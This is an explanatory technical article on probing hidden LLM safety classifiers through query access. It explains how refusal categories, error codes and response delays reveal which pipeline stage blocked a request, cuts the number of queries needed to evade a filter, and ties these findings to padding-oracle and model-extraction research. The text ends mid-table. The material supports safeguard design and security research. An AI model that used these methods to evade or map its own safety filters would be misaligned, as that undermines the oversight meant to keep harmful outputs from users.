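# Black-box probing of hidden AI safeguards through refusal and error signals

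## Hidden safeguards and the attacker who can only send queries

Companies that run large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, commonly add automatic filters, or safeguards. These inspect requests and answers and block any that look harmful, such as those about making a chemical weapon. Developers seldom publish a filter's full rules, weights or numerical settings. But anyone with an account can send requests and see which ones the system refuses, and each response reveals a little about the filter. Black-box probing means collecting these responses to work out what a hidden filter blocks and what it allows.

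*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, traces attacks on trained classifiers to well before chatbots, citing theoretical work from 1988 and studies of spam filters from 2004. It defines query access as the ability to submit inputs to a model and receive its predictions. A black-box attacker has query access but knows little or nothing else about the system, while a white-box attacker knows everything, including the training data and the architecture. Outsiders who face a commercial filter usually have partial knowledge, because developers publish papers about the general design of their safeguards but keep the details private.

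### The pipeline around a deployed model

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described its filters in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). An input classifier scores each request before the language model begins to answer. Anthropic also trained the model itself to decline some requests. An output classifier scores the answer at every token (a word or a piece of a word) as the model produces it, and stops the text as soon as a score passes a fixed limit. Both classifiers are language models that Anthropic retrained for this single task. The training examples came largely from a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of permitted and forbidden content. The list permits explanations of high-school chemistry, for example, but not of how to purify restricted chemicals.

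McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025), in *STACK*, put this arrangement into a formula. Write $q$ for the request and $m(q)$ for the model's answer. The input classifier $f_q$ and the output classifier $f_r$ each return a score between 0 and 1, and each has its own threshold, $t_q$ and $t_r$. The caller then receives

$$
p(q)=\begin{cases} m(q) & \text{if } f_q(q)<t_q \ \text{ and } \ f_r(m(q))<t_r,\\ \text{a refusal} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}
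$$

To get through, a harmful request must score low on the input filter and draw an answer that scores low on the output filter. If the output filter scores the answer as it is generated, $f_r(m(q))$ amounts to the highest score that any prefix of the answer reaches, since the system cannot undo a stop.

The formula has no separate term for the model's own trained refusals because $m(q)$ already includes them. When the model declines, $m(q)$ is a sentence such as "I can't help with that", both scores stay low, and the pipeline passes the sentence on. A refusal that reaches the caller may therefore have come from the input classifier, the model or the output classifier.

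Newer systems have more layers than the formula describes. An output classifier that checks only the answer can miss harmful content in coded language, which may look innocent without the question. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore built a classifier that scores the answer together with the request. To save computing, they also split the screening between two classifiers. The first uses little compute and screens all traffic. It passes suspicious exchanges, about 10% of the total in one version, to a slower and more accurate classifier. Only the second can refuse, so the system can tolerate many false alarms from the first.

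The response to a flagged request also varies. On Claude Opus 5.5, a flagged request about biology or cybersecurity goes to a less capable model and the user sees a notice, while an attempt to extract Opus 5.5's internal reasoning is blocked outright, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. Its classifiers check everything the model takes in, including files, web search results and stored memory. Anthropic also says it is building signals of how much it trusts an account into these safeguards. The same sentence could then pass from one account and fail from another, and what probers learn about the filter might hold only for the account they used.

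### Thresholds and the two kinds of error

The scoring function and the threshold together determine the filter's decision boundary, the set of inputs at which it switches from allowing to blocking. Wherever the boundary lies, the filter can block a harmless input (a false positive) or allow a harmful one (a false negative).

In an invented example, a classifier scores ten requests. The six harmless requests score 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.55 and 0.65, and the four harmful ones score 0.45, 0.60, 0.80 and 0.95. The filter blocks every request that scores at or above the threshold.

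| Threshold | False positives (of 6 harmless) | False negatives (of 4 harmful) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 2 |

No threshold brings both columns to zero, because the classifier ranks two harmless requests above a harmful one, and only a better classifier could correct that ranking.

Developers often decide how many refusals they will tolerate and then set the threshold to match. Cunningham and colleagues calibrated several of their classifiers to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot exchanges. Their final system flagged 0.05% of real traffic in a trial alongside the live service, whereas the system of Sharma and colleagues had added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. Per million requests, those rates amount to about 500 and 3,800 refusals, respectively. McKenzie and colleagues let their experimental filters refuse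 15% of a set of harmless queries, a rate they themselves call impractically high. The refusal rate matters when interpreting any attack result, because a filter allowed to refuse that often ought to be harder to evade than the same filter held to a rate acceptable in a commercial service.

A developer can also move the boundary by retraining the classifier. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it deliberately blocked almost all biology queries. In Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, a reporter found that asking "What is protein?" triggered a switch to a weaker model, though the same question got a normal answer a day later. In August the company rewrote the filter's constitution and retrained it, which cut biology-related switches by about 85% in its own tests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026)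 uses the term "safety margin" for content that is very likely harmless but that the filter blocks anyway. A refusal inside this margin doesn't show a prober where the harmful region begins. Retraining makes probing harder still, because a map of the biology filter from July would have been badly wrong by mid-August.

### What a developer can keep secret

Sharma and colleagues say they left out certain details of their method "to preserve system security". Developers can hide at least six things about a filter in this way, some of which are easier to uncover through queries than others.

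- The existence of the filter. A visible refusal gives this away at the first blocked request. Concealment takes an altered answer in place of a refusal, and Anthropic tried exactly that with Fable 5, as the next paragraphs describe.
- The policy, meaning the kinds of content that the filter should catch. Developers publish much of it themselves, and queries on either side of a suspected line can fill in some of the rest. The outline is probably the easiest thing to learn.
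- The training data. Vassilev and colleagues list attacks that infer whether a particular example was in a training set, or that reconstruct examples outright. A filter that returns one word per query gives such attacks little to work with.
- The weights, the numbers inside the classifier. Many different sets of weights produce the same decisions, so blocked-or-allowed responses cannot in general single out the true ones. An attacker may not care, if a working imitation will do.
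- The threshold. With scores in hand, an outsider can close in on it by finding the highest score that passes and the lowest that fails.
- The stage that blocked. How much a caller can tell about this depends on what the developer puts into the refusal, and on side effects such as delay.

A caller who sees only a filter's decisions cannot determine its numerical threshold. For any strictly increasing function $g$, a filter that blocks when $f(x)\ge t$ makes the same decisions as one that blocks when $g(f(x))\ge g(t)$, although their scores and thresholds can differ. No number of yes-or-no responses can distinguish the two filters. The caller can still learn the boundary between blocked and allowed requests, which is all that matters to someone trying to get a request through.

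Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a safeguard that would weaken its answers to requests about cutting-edge AI development without telling the user. The system card, a 319-page safety document, disclosed the safeguard, which Anthropic expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers and developers protested within hours of the release, and Anthropic made the safeguard visible in less than two days (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Because the critics learned of the safeguard from the system card, the episode doesn't show whether queries would have exposed it.

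*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's explanation: "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust". According to the company, an invisible filter could be narrower and ship sooner. Anthropic went on to call its choice to hide the filter the wrong tradeoff, but it did not withdraw the premise that a developer who shows users when a filter acts also has to build a stronger filter.

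### Evading, identifying, copying

People who speak of "breaking" a filter may mean any of three aims, and the aims call for different amounts of knowledge.

Evasion means finding a harmful input that the filter allows. One such input is enough. Against a language model, the attacker must also get a useful answer to the original question, so McKenzie and colleagues score the response against the original, undisguised request. Developers worry most about the universal jailbreak, a single attack text that gets many different harmful requests past a safeguard. Sharma and colleagues reason that a non-expert carrying out a dangerous process would need detailed answers to a long series of questions, so one lucky answer would help little.

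Identification means working out which component acted. An attacker who cannot tell a filter's block from the model's own refusal does not know what to change. Auditors and developers want the same information for innocent reasons, such as deciding whether to reword a request or send it to another model.

Extraction here means building a surrogate, a copy that agrees with the hidden filter on most inputs. Vassilev and colleagues use the term more broadly, for any attack that draws out information about a model, such as its architecture or parameters. A surrogate is useful only if it also agrees with the filter on inputs close to the boundary between allowed and blocked, which are rare in ordinary traffic. The final system of Cunningham and colleagues flagged 0.05% of traffic, so a surrogate that allowed everything would agree with it on 99.95% of ordinary requests and still be useless.

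Attackers can evade a detector without first extracting a copy of it. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector for phishing pages, fake websites that imitate real ones to steal passwords. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector's image classifier had marked as uncertain. The people behind those pages had cropped, masked or blurred images, without modelling the detector or running any optimisation. Extraction can still help with evasion. Researchers got past the email protection of the security company Proofpoint by training a shadow model and applying what they learned from it to the real system. An attacker with a good copy can test ideas on it privately and query the original only at the end.

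### Scores and decisions

An oracle is a system whose responses to chosen questions leak information about a secret. Oracles differ in how much they leak per question, and Vassilev and colleagues divide black-box evasion attacks on this basis. In a score-based attack, the attacker sees the classifier's numerical confidence, while in a decision-based attack, the attacker sees only the final label, such as blocked or allowed.

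Suppose a filter has a blocking threshold of 0.5, and a small change to an input lowers its score from 0.91 to 0.74. With score feedback, the attacker learns that the change helped and can continue in the same direction, but an attacker with only decision feedback sees "blocked" both times and learns almost nothing.

Some filters return confidence scores. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) presents an open-weight filter that returns a verdict, a policy category and a confidence value for that category. An application can use the score to block high-confidence cases automatically and send doubtful ones to a human reviewer, and it need not show the score to the end user. A refusal from Anthropic's API usually names a policy area, such as biology or cybersecurity, which gives an attacker somewhat more information than a yes or no, but the documented response contains no confidence value.

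Each of these aims takes queries, many of which will be flagged, meaning that the filter classifies them as harmful. As of September 2026, Anthropic charges for requests that its filters refuse before any output in three categories: biology, the development of competing AI models, and attempts to extract the model's reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the charge is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, and the company chose categories in which it measures few false positives. Anthropic doesn't charge for early refusals over cybersecurity, but all refused requests count against the account's rate limits. A biologist whose harmless question trips the filter pays the same charge as an attacker. The developer also pays, because the classifiers run on everyone's traffic; those of Sharma and colleagues added 23.7% to the computing cost of answering.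 How many queries does it take to evade a hidden filter, identify the component that acted, or copy the filter, and how much of the cost falls on the attacker rather than on the developer and users who meant no harm?

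## What refusals, error codes and delays reveal

How many queries a prober needs depends partly on how much each response reveals. Information theory measures this in bits, one bit being the information in the result of a fair coin toss. If a response can take several forms, and the prober expects form $i$ with probability $p_i$, the average information per response is

$$
H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i .
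$$

For $K$ possible forms, $H$ is at most $\log_2 K$, and it reaches that limit only if all the forms are equally likely. A filter that returns only "allowed" or "blocked" therefore reveals at most 1 bit per query.

A prober who sends mostly harmful requests learns much less per query. If the filter blocks 99% of the queries, $H$ falls to about 0.08 bits. Each block carries only about 0.01 bits because the prober expected it, while the occasional pass carries 6.6 bits. The probabilities describe the prober's expectations, so the prober learns almost nothing when the system refuses something that the published policy plainly forbids.

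If the response also names the stage that stopped the query, there are four possible outcomes (allowed, blocked by the input classifier, declined by the model, blocked by the output classifier) and the limit rises to 2 bits. The stage label adds the most information when almost every query fails. For example, suppose a hypothetical pipeline allows 1% of queries, the input classifier blocks 60%, the model declines 25% and the output classifier blocks 14%. The average response then carries about 1.4 bits, about 17 times as much as a response that shows only whether the query was allowed, at the same 99% failure rate.

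Finer labels raise the limit further. A response that rates a text at one of four severity levels in each of four categories has 256 possible forms, so it can carry up to 8 bits. A score between 0 and 1 with three decimals can carry almost 10. Actual responses carry less, because categories overlap and filters rate most text as safe in all of them. A bit count also doesn't measure how useful the information is. A prober who wants one harmful request to pass may gain nothing from learning that the filter rates a text as violent but not hateful.

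### Telling the stages apart

McKenzie and colleagues, who work mainly at the research organisation FAR.AI and the UK AI Security Institute, classify pipelines by how much access an outsider has to each component:

- In a separable pipeline, the attacker can query each component on its own. Open-weight filters, which anyone can download, allow this. Some providers have also offered a moderation service that callers can query separately from the language model.
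- In a semi-separable pipeline, the attacker can query only the whole system but can see or infer which component blocked a request.
- In an inseparable pipeline, the attacker learns only that the request failed.

A second distinction is between white-box and black-box access. McKenzie and colleagues placed the 2025 interface of Claude Opus 4 in the semi-separable, black-box class because its responses disclosed which component had blocked a query. OpenAI's GPT-5 did not disclose this directly, but the researchers report that a caller could infer it over successive queries from side channels, which are unintended signals such as response times. They describe the inseparable black-box case as extremely restrictive for an attacker and probably unrealistic, but they recommend uniform refusals, which would move a system closer to it.

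A combination lock shows why the stage matters. Suppose the lock has three dials with 100 positions each. If the lock either opens or stays shut, a thief may have to try all 1,000,000 combinations. If each dial clicks at its correct position, the thief can set them one at a time, in at most 300 tries. The same arithmetic applies to a pipeline in which a random attempt would pass the three stages with probabilities $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$. If the stages are independent, the expected number of attempts is

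$$
\frac{1}{p_1p_2p_3}\ \text{ without stage labels, and }\ \frac{1}{p_1}+\frac{1}{p_2}+\frac{1}{p_3}\ \text{ with them,}
$$

provided that the attacker can solve each stage separately and keep the part that works. With each probability at 1%, the totals are again 1,000,000 and 300.

Real safeguards fit these assumptions only roughly. The stages act in order, so a block by the input classifier hides what the model and the output classifier would have done. The attacker can still solve the stages in that order, so this alone does not eliminate the saving. Interference between the parts is a bigger obstacle. McKenzie and colleagues found that the material they added to get past the classifiers sometimes made the model's answers less helpful or less relevant. The stages are also unlikely to be independent. If a request that passes one filter is more likely than average to pass the next, an attacker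 without stage labels needs fewer than 1,000,000 attempts, so the labels save fewer attempts.

The researchers' own results are consistent with the arithmetic. The attack that used stage information succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 33% for the attack that didn't use it. But the attacks also differed in other ways. The researchers prepared the second attack on a substitute pipeline that they controlled, so the gap doesn't measure the value of the stage label alone.

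Blocks are harder to classify in newer designs. The system of Cunningham and colleagues scores the answer together with the request, so a block no longer shows which of the two caused it. A caller may still be able to tell the filter's blocks from the model's own refusals. In *Behind the Refusal*, a paper from the security company Mindgard and Lancaster University, Hackett and Garraghan (2026) report detecting the presence of a safeguard with 100% accuracy and distinguishing its blocks from the model's refusals with an average F1 score of 98%. The F1 score is a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms.

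### What providers tell their callers

Providers publish much of this information. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* lists three kinds of refusal, each with its own format. When a safety classifier intervenes, the caller receives a successful response (HTTP status code 200) with the "stop_reason" field set to "refusal". Input that fails validation returns a 400 error. When the model itself declines, the caller receives ordinary text. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists seven possible values for the "stop_reason" field, and the other six cover events such as a completed answer or a length limit.

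On that account, a caller can tell a classifier's block from the model's own refusal from the response alone. But in another guide on Anthropic's developer site, *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) write that the model's own refusals also carry the value "refusal", and that the category field identifies the classifier that blocked. Since that field can be empty, a caller could not always distinguish a block from a refusal. The guide dates from June 2026, and the practice may have changed since.

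Claude's classifier refusals have become more detailed. In 2025, they came with no additional message, according to Anthropic. By June 2026, Anthropic had added four categories and a short explanation, and by November there were five categories. If the model's own refusals arrive as text, a caller in 2025 could distinguish an answer, a refusal in text and a classifier refusal. These three outcomes carry at most 1.6 bits of information. Five categories, plus classifier refusals without a category, bring the total to eight outcomes, which carry at most 3 bits. Anthropic also began charging for some refusals only recently. In June, refusals before any output were free and did not count against rate limits.

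OpenAI ties more of its signals to the account than to individual requests. It sorts GPT-5 requests by risk, and an organisation that repeatedly reaches the high levels receives an error and a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for seven days, OpenAI ends the organisation's access to the model. An error that follows a series of requests is harder to interpret than an immediate block, because the caller may not know which requests contributed to it.

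OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes a similar arrangement for its specialised cybersecurity models, except that customers whose data OpenAI does not retain may also get an error for an individual request, sometimes partway through a streamed answer. OpenAI does not explain the difference, but a company that keeps no record of past requests has less evidence for judging an account over time.

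Delays can also reveal hidden checks. OpenAI may hold back a streamed answer while it runs extra checks on a user who might be violating its policies. If the request passes, the answer begins late, and if it fails, no text appears. A late answer therefore suggests that the request triggered extra checks and passed them, but long prompts and busy servers also slow responses. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* tells users that a notice about an extra check does not by itself mean that the company has found a violation.

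Microsoft's filter for models on its Azure cloud service returns more detail. It rates text for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, each as safe, low, medium or high, which resembles a score with only four values. One of Microsoft's code examples filters medium and high severity but lets low through, so a developer can see that a text passed with a rating of low. A sample error from Microsoft shows the rating for each category and identifies the custom word list that triggered the block.

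OpenAI also publishes numerical scores, but their purpose is to help developers protect their own users. Its *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a free model that rates text and images. A developer can request these ratings together with an answer, and OpenAI notes that the language model still generates the answer normally. The scores are therefore not evidence about OpenAI's own blocking decisions. They would help an attacker only if the hidden filter closely resembled the public one, so McKenzie and colleagues advise developers not to expose models closely resembling their filters through moderation services.

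| Provider | Event | What the caller receives | Date of the documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A classifier blocks a request or stops an answer | Status 200, stop reason "refusal", an explanation, and one of five categories ("cyber", "bio", "frontier_llm", "reasoning_extraction", "general_harms"); category and explanation can be empty | Undated; as of November 2026 |
| Anthropic | Input fails validation | Error 400 | Undated; as of November 2026 |
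| Anthropic | The model declines | Ordinary text | Undated; as of November 2026 |
| OpenAI | Repeated high-risk requests to GPT-5 | An error and a warning email, then loss of access; "identifier blocked" for an individual user | Undated; as of November 2026 |
| OpenAI | Suspicious cybersecurity activity | Error code "cyber_policy" | Undated; as of November 2026 |
| OpenAI | Extra check on a biology or cybersecurity request | A slower response, sometimes with no content | Undated; as of July 2026 |
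| OpenAI | A developer submits content to the moderation model | An overall flag, plus a flag and a score from 0 to 1 for each of 13 categories | 2 June 2026 |
| Microsoft | The Azure filter rates a text | One of four severity levels in each of four categories | Undated; as of 2025 |
| Microsoft | The Azure filter blocks a prompt | Error 400, code "content_filter", with the rating for each category | Undated |

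These signals go to the developer who calls the model, and people using the developer's application see only what it passes on. The same filter can therefore reveal several bits of information to an API customer but only one bit to someone using a customer-service chatbot.

Honest developers need these signals to keep their products working. Anthropic's API returns classifier refusals as successful responses, so monitoring error rates alone will miss them. A refusal can interrupt an answer halfway, and the application has to detect this to discard the fragment. Sending the same request to the same model usually produces another refusal, so the developer needs to know the reason for the refusal to decide whether to switch models or clear the conversation.

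Developers can sometimes use the refusal category to work out how to fix a request. For example, some developers keep records of a model's reasoning by asking it to write that reasoning in a field of a structured response. Anthropic's filter may flag this as an attempt to extract hidden reasoning. Anthropic doesn't recommend a fallback model for that category and advises changing the prompt instead. Without the category, a developer might spend days rewording the wrong part of the request.

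Companies with many users have another reason to want detail. OpenAI lets them attach a stable identifier to each user, so that OpenAI can block one person without blocking the rest of the organisation. When a legitimate request keeps failing, OpenAI's support staff ask for the exact safety message, the model, the time and the request's identifier. Such complaints would be harder to investigate if every failure looked the same.

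### Padding oracles

In a well-documented case from cryptography, error messages made sound encryption breakable. In the RSA system, a sender turns a message into a large number $m$ and computes $c=m^e \bmod n$, where $e$ and $n$ are public. Recovering $m$ from $c$ should require the private key. Under the PKCS #1 standard of the 1990s, the sender first padded the message so that every block began with the bytes 0 and 2, and the receiver checked for these bytes after decryption.

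Daniel Bleichenbacher (1998), in *Chosen Ciphertext Attacks Against Protocols Based on the RSA Encryption Standard PKCS #1*, turned this check into an oracle. Some servers running SSL, the protocol that then protected web traffic, returned a distinct error when the padding was wrong. An eavesdropper who had recorded $c$ could choose a number $s$ and send the server $c\,s^e \bmod n$, which decrypts to $ms \bmod n$. If $n$ is $k$ bytes long and $B=2^{8(k-2)}$, a block that begins with 0 and 2 lies between $2B$ and $3B$. Acceptance therefore told the attacker that, for some whole number $r$,

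$$
\frac{2B+rn}{s}\ \le\ m\ <\ \frac{3B+rn}{s}.
$$

Each acceptance narrowed the range in which $m$ could lie. At first the server rejected almost every attempt, and each rejection revealed very little. Once the range was small, the attacker could choose values of $s$ with a fair chance of acceptance, and each acceptance roughly halved the remaining range. About a million queries recovered the message, which in SSL was the secret from which both sides derived their session keys. The attacker did this without learning the private key or breaking RSA itself.

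Serge Vaudenay (2002), in *Security Flaws Induced by CBC Padding*, found a cheaper attack on a different kind of encryption. Ciphers that work on fixed-size blocks need padding to fill the last one. A common rule adds one byte with the value 1, or two bytes with the value 2, and so on. In the mode called cipher block chaining (CBC), the receiver decrypts a block $C_i$ and combines the result with the previous encrypted block by the exclusive-or operation:

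$$
P_i=D(C_i)\oplus C_{i-1}.
$$

An attacker who wants to read $C_i$ can put a chosen block, $R$, in front of it. The receiver then computes $D(C_i)\oplus R$ and checks its padding. The attacker tries up to 256 values for the last byte of $R$ until the padding error disappears. The last byte of the result is then almost certainly 1, which reveals the last byte of $D(C_i)$ and, with the real $C_{i-1}$, the last byte of the original plaintext block. The attacker then aims for two bytes of padding to recover the byte before it, and so on through the block.

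Guessing a whole 16-byte block at once would take up to $256^{16}$ attempts. The padding error lets an attacker check each byte separately, so the attempts for each byte add instead of multiplying, and the total is about $16\times 256=4{,}096$ at most.

Differences in response time can reveal the cause of a failure even after a system is repaired to return the same error every time. TLS, the successor to SSL, already encrypted its error messages and closed the connection after a failure, which blocked the original attack. *Password Interception in a SSL/TLS Channel* (Canvel, Hiltgen and colleagues, 2003) instead measured the delay before the error. A server that found bad padding skipped the next step, an integrity check on the message, and so responded sooner. The researchers recovered a password in less than an hour from an email program that logged in repeatedly, sending the same password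 over each new connection.

The 2006 version of TLS required servers to return the same error for bad padding and a failed integrity check, and to perform the integrity check even when the padding was wrong. The specification described the remaining timing difference as too small to exploit. In 2013 Nadhem AlFardan and Kenneth Paterson exploited it in *Lucky Thirteen*. Their basic attack needed about eight million connections to recover one block, so the repair had made the attack far harder but not impossible.

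Bleichenbacher's attack also kept working after designers introduced a fix. Servers were supposed to respond to bad padding by substituting a random secret and continuing, so that the connection would fail later in the same way whatever the cause. In *Return Of Bleichenbacher's Oracle Threat* (2018), Hanno Böck, Juraj Somorovsky and Craig Young still found vulnerable servers at 27 of the 100 most popular web domains, including Facebook's. Some servers returned different error codes, while others closed the connection in some cases and let it time out in others.

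Timing attacks did not depend on padding either. In *Remote Timing Attacks Are Practical*, David Brumley and Dan Boneh (2003) extracted a server's private key over a local network by measuring how long decryption took. The 2018 version of TLS removed RSA key exchange and CBC mode.

### A padding check and a learned filter

AI pipelines can be probed in a similar way. An outsider sends chosen inputs to a system whose parts may each be strong, and learns from how it reports failure. The history also gives a reason to doubt that identical refusal messages alone would hide which stage blocked a request, since a request stopped by an input classifier can fail sooner than one stopped after the model has started writing. McKenzie and colleagues propose the remedy that TLS adopted in 2006, which is to run every stage even after one has flagged the request.

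A padding check, however, applies an exact and public rule. In Bleichenbacher's attack, each time the server accepted a message, the attacker learned an inequality that $m$ had to satisfy and could combine it with all the earlier ones. A learned filter has no such published rule. If it blocks one sentence, it may still let a close paraphrase through, and the prober cannot deduce which paraphrases will pass. The responses still carry information, but the prober has to generalise from them and may generalise wrongly.

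An encrypted message that an attacker has recorded never changes, so every response helps to recover the same secret. Retraining a filter makes old observations less reliable, but the 2003 attack on an email password shows the risk of relying on resets. TLS used new keys for every connection, yet the attack worked because the password stayed the same. Retraining likewise leaves in place any weakness that the new version shares with the old one.

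Evading a learned filter is in one respect easier than recovering a recorded message. The attacker needs only one harmful request that passes, and there may be many such requests, whereas the message has a single correct value and a partial answer may be worthless.

Leaks through error messages are also harder to fix in language models than in cryptography. An honest web browser almost never sends bad padding, so hiding the reason for a padding error did not affect ordinary users. Honest users of language models regularly trigger filters, and developers rely on the error details. Cryptographers could also change the order of operations. Modern protocols verify that a message is authentic before acting on its contents, so the receiver rejects an altered message without checking its padding. A language-model filter has no comparable test, because any customer may write any sentence, and a probing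 request can be identical to one from a chemistry teacher.

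## How many queries it takes in theory to find or learn a boundary

Cryptographers could calculate how many queries a padding attack needed because the padding check followed an exact rule. Theorists have made similar calculations for learned filters by assuming that the boundary between allowed and blocked inputs has a simple shape. In this work, an input is a list of $d$ numbers, called features, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image or the count of each word in an email. Learning theorists call a query that returns only a label, "allowed" or "blocked", a membership query, because the label shows whether the input belongs to the set of blocked inputs.

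### Binary search along a line

Suppose an attacker knows one allowed input, $a$, and one blocked input, $b$, and looks at the points between them, $a+s(b-a)$ for $s$ from 0 to 1. Somewhere on this line the filter switches from allowing to blocking. The attacker queries the midpoint. If the filter blocks it, there is a switch in the first half, and if the filter allows it, there is one in the second half. Each further query halves the remaining interval, so the number of queries needed to locate the boundary to within a fraction $\eta$ of the line is

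$$
k=\left\lceil \log_2\frac{1}{\eta}\right\rceil .
$$

For $\eta=1/10{,}000$ this gives 14 queries, since 13 halvings leave 1/8,192 of the line and 14 leave 1/16,384. Locating the boundary to one part in a million takes 20 queries. No other method has a better worst case, because no single query is guaranteed to rule out more than half of the remaining positions.

The calculation assumes that every response is correct. If the filter returned the wrong label at random in 5% of cases, all 14 responses would be correct only about 49% of the time, and one early error would confine the search to the wrong half. The attacker could repeat each query and use the majority response, but this would take several times as many queries. The search also finds only one crossing, so if the line passes through two separate blocked regions, the attacker may never learn of the second.

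### Linear filters, with scores and without

The simplest boundary in many dimensions is flat. A linear classifier multiplies each feature $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$, adds the results and a constant $\beta$, and blocks the input if the total, $w\cdot x+\beta$, is positive. Many early spam filters worked this way.

Some linear classifiers also return a score. In logistic regression, the score is $p(x)=1/(1+e^{-(w\cdot x+\beta)})$, which rearranges to

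$$
w\cdot x+\beta=\ln\frac{p(x)}{1-p(x)} .
$$

The attacker chooses $x$ and receives $p(x)$, so each query gives one linear equation in the $d+1$ unknowns $w_1,\dots,w_d$ and $\beta$. If none of the equations follows from the others, $d+1$ queries are necessary and sufficient to recover the classifier exactly.

In an example filter with two features, the input $(0,0)$ scores 0.018, so $\beta$ is about $-4$. The input $(1,0)$ scores 0.047, so the total is about $-3$ and $w_1$ is about 1. The input $(0,1)$ scores 0.119, so the total is about $-2$ and $w_2$ is about 2. The boundary is therefore the line $x_1+2x_2=4$. The attacker found it with three queries, all of which the filter allowed.

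In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) tried this on logistic models that they had trained as stand-ins for commercial ones. They needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and their copies agreed with the originals on every input they tested. At the prices Google then charged for predictions, each copy would have cost less than 10 cents. The cost depends on the number of features, not the amount of training data, so a model that was expensive to train can be cheap to copy. The attacker can also choose all the queries in advance and send them in one batch.

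An attacker who sees only labels can get an equation only from a point on the boundary, where $w\cdot x+\beta=0$. Multiplying $w$ and $\beta$ by the same positive number changes no label, so only $d$ unknowns matter, and $d$ suitably spread boundary points determine them. Finding each point takes a binary search of roughly 14 queries. With 1,000 features, the attacker needs 1,001 queries when scores are visible and roughly $1{,}000\times 14=14{,}000$ when only labels are, plus a few to find an allowed and a blocked end for each line.

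No method that uses only labels can need far fewer queries than that. Specifying 1,000 numbers, each with 10,000 possible values, takes about 13,300 bits. A label provides at most 1 bit, so identifying any such set takes at least about 13,300 labels in the worst case. A score with 16 significant digits, which Amazon's prediction service returned in 2016, can provide about 53 bits.

Tramèr and colleagues measured a wider gap. Their label-only line searches took about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as the method that used scores. Higher precision may explain part of the difference, since 50 halvings shrink an interval by a factor of about $10^{15}$. They used fewer queries when they accepted small errors, with a method they call adaptive retraining. They trained a copy on some labelled queries, sent new queries where the copy was least certain, and trained it again. After 827 queries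 on average, the copy agreed with the original on more than 99% of tested inputs.

All of these counts assume a filter that makes no random errors and does not change during the attack. Binary search also requires a known starting point on each side of the boundary and the freedom to choose any real-valued input. Attackers often lack that freedom because some services accept raw data, such as a person's occupation, and convert it into features themselves. A caller then can't raise one feature by 0.01, so line searches fail. Under this restriction, adaptive retraining still worked about as well on the linear models that Tramèr and colleagues tested.

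### The cheapest input that passes

A spammer doesn't need to know a spam filter's weights if a slightly altered advertisement gets through. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, built a theory around this narrower aim, which they called adversarial classifier reverse engineering, or ACRE. The attacker has an ideal input $x^A$, such as the advertisement in its most persuasive form, which the filter blocks. Every departure from it has a cost,

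$$
a(x)=\sum_i a_i\,|x_i-x_i^A| ,
$$

where $a_i$ is the price of changing feature $i$ by one unit. Removing the product's name would cost a spammer more than removing an ordinary word. The minimal adversarial cost is the lowest value of $a(x)$ among all the inputs that the filter allows.

Lowd and Meek call a class of filters ACRE learnable if some algorithm always finds an allowed input of minimal cost with a polynomial number of queries, meaning a number that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size (such as $d^2$, but not $2^d$). They measure size by the number of features and the lengths of the descriptions of the filter and two starting inputs, one allowed and one blocked. The class is ACRE $k$-learnable if the algorithm guarantees only a cost within $k$ times the minimum.

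For linear filters with continuous features, Lowd and Meek proved that the attacker can get within a factor of $1+\varepsilon$ of the minimum, for any $\varepsilon$ above zero. Their algorithm has four steps:

1. Start from the blocked input and change its features one at a time to match the allowed one. The change that flips the label reveals a feature with a non-zero weight and the direction in which it acts. This takes at most $d$ queries.
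2. Use binary search on that feature to reach a point close to the boundary.
3. From there, measure how far each of the other features must move to flip the label. A feature with a large weight needs only a short move.
4. Return to $x^A$ and change only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost until the filter allows the input.

One feature is enough because each unit of change to a feature has the same effect, however much the attacker has already changed. Suppose the total must fall by 12. A unit of feature A lowers it by 3 and costs 1, while a unit of feature B lowers it by 4 and costs 2. Changing only A costs 4, changing only B costs 6, and any mixture costs between 4 and 6.

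Yes-or-no features, such as whether an email contains a word, are harder because the attacker cannot change them by small amounts. A word with a tiny weight affects the label only if the other words bring the total almost exactly to the threshold. Finding such a combination amounts to the subset-sum problem of choosing numbers from a list that add up to a target. Lowd and Meek used this to prove that deciding whether a given word ever matters is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

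A weaker guarantee is still provable if every change counts equally. The attacker can then find a message that passes with at most twice the minimum number of changes. The search starts from an allowed message and moves it closer to the ideal message by undoing a change, or replacing two changes with one, whenever the filter still allows the result. If a solution with fewer than half as many changes existed, its most effective change would do more than the two least effective changes in the current message combined, so the search could still replace those two and would not have stopped.

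To test the algorithm, Lowd and Meek trained two linear spam filters, a naive Bayes model and a maximum entropy model, on 500,000 Hotmail messages that the recipients had labelled by hand. Each filter blocked 10% of legitimate email, and the attacker could change only words from a given list.

| Filter | Word list | Median changes | Median queries | Most queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
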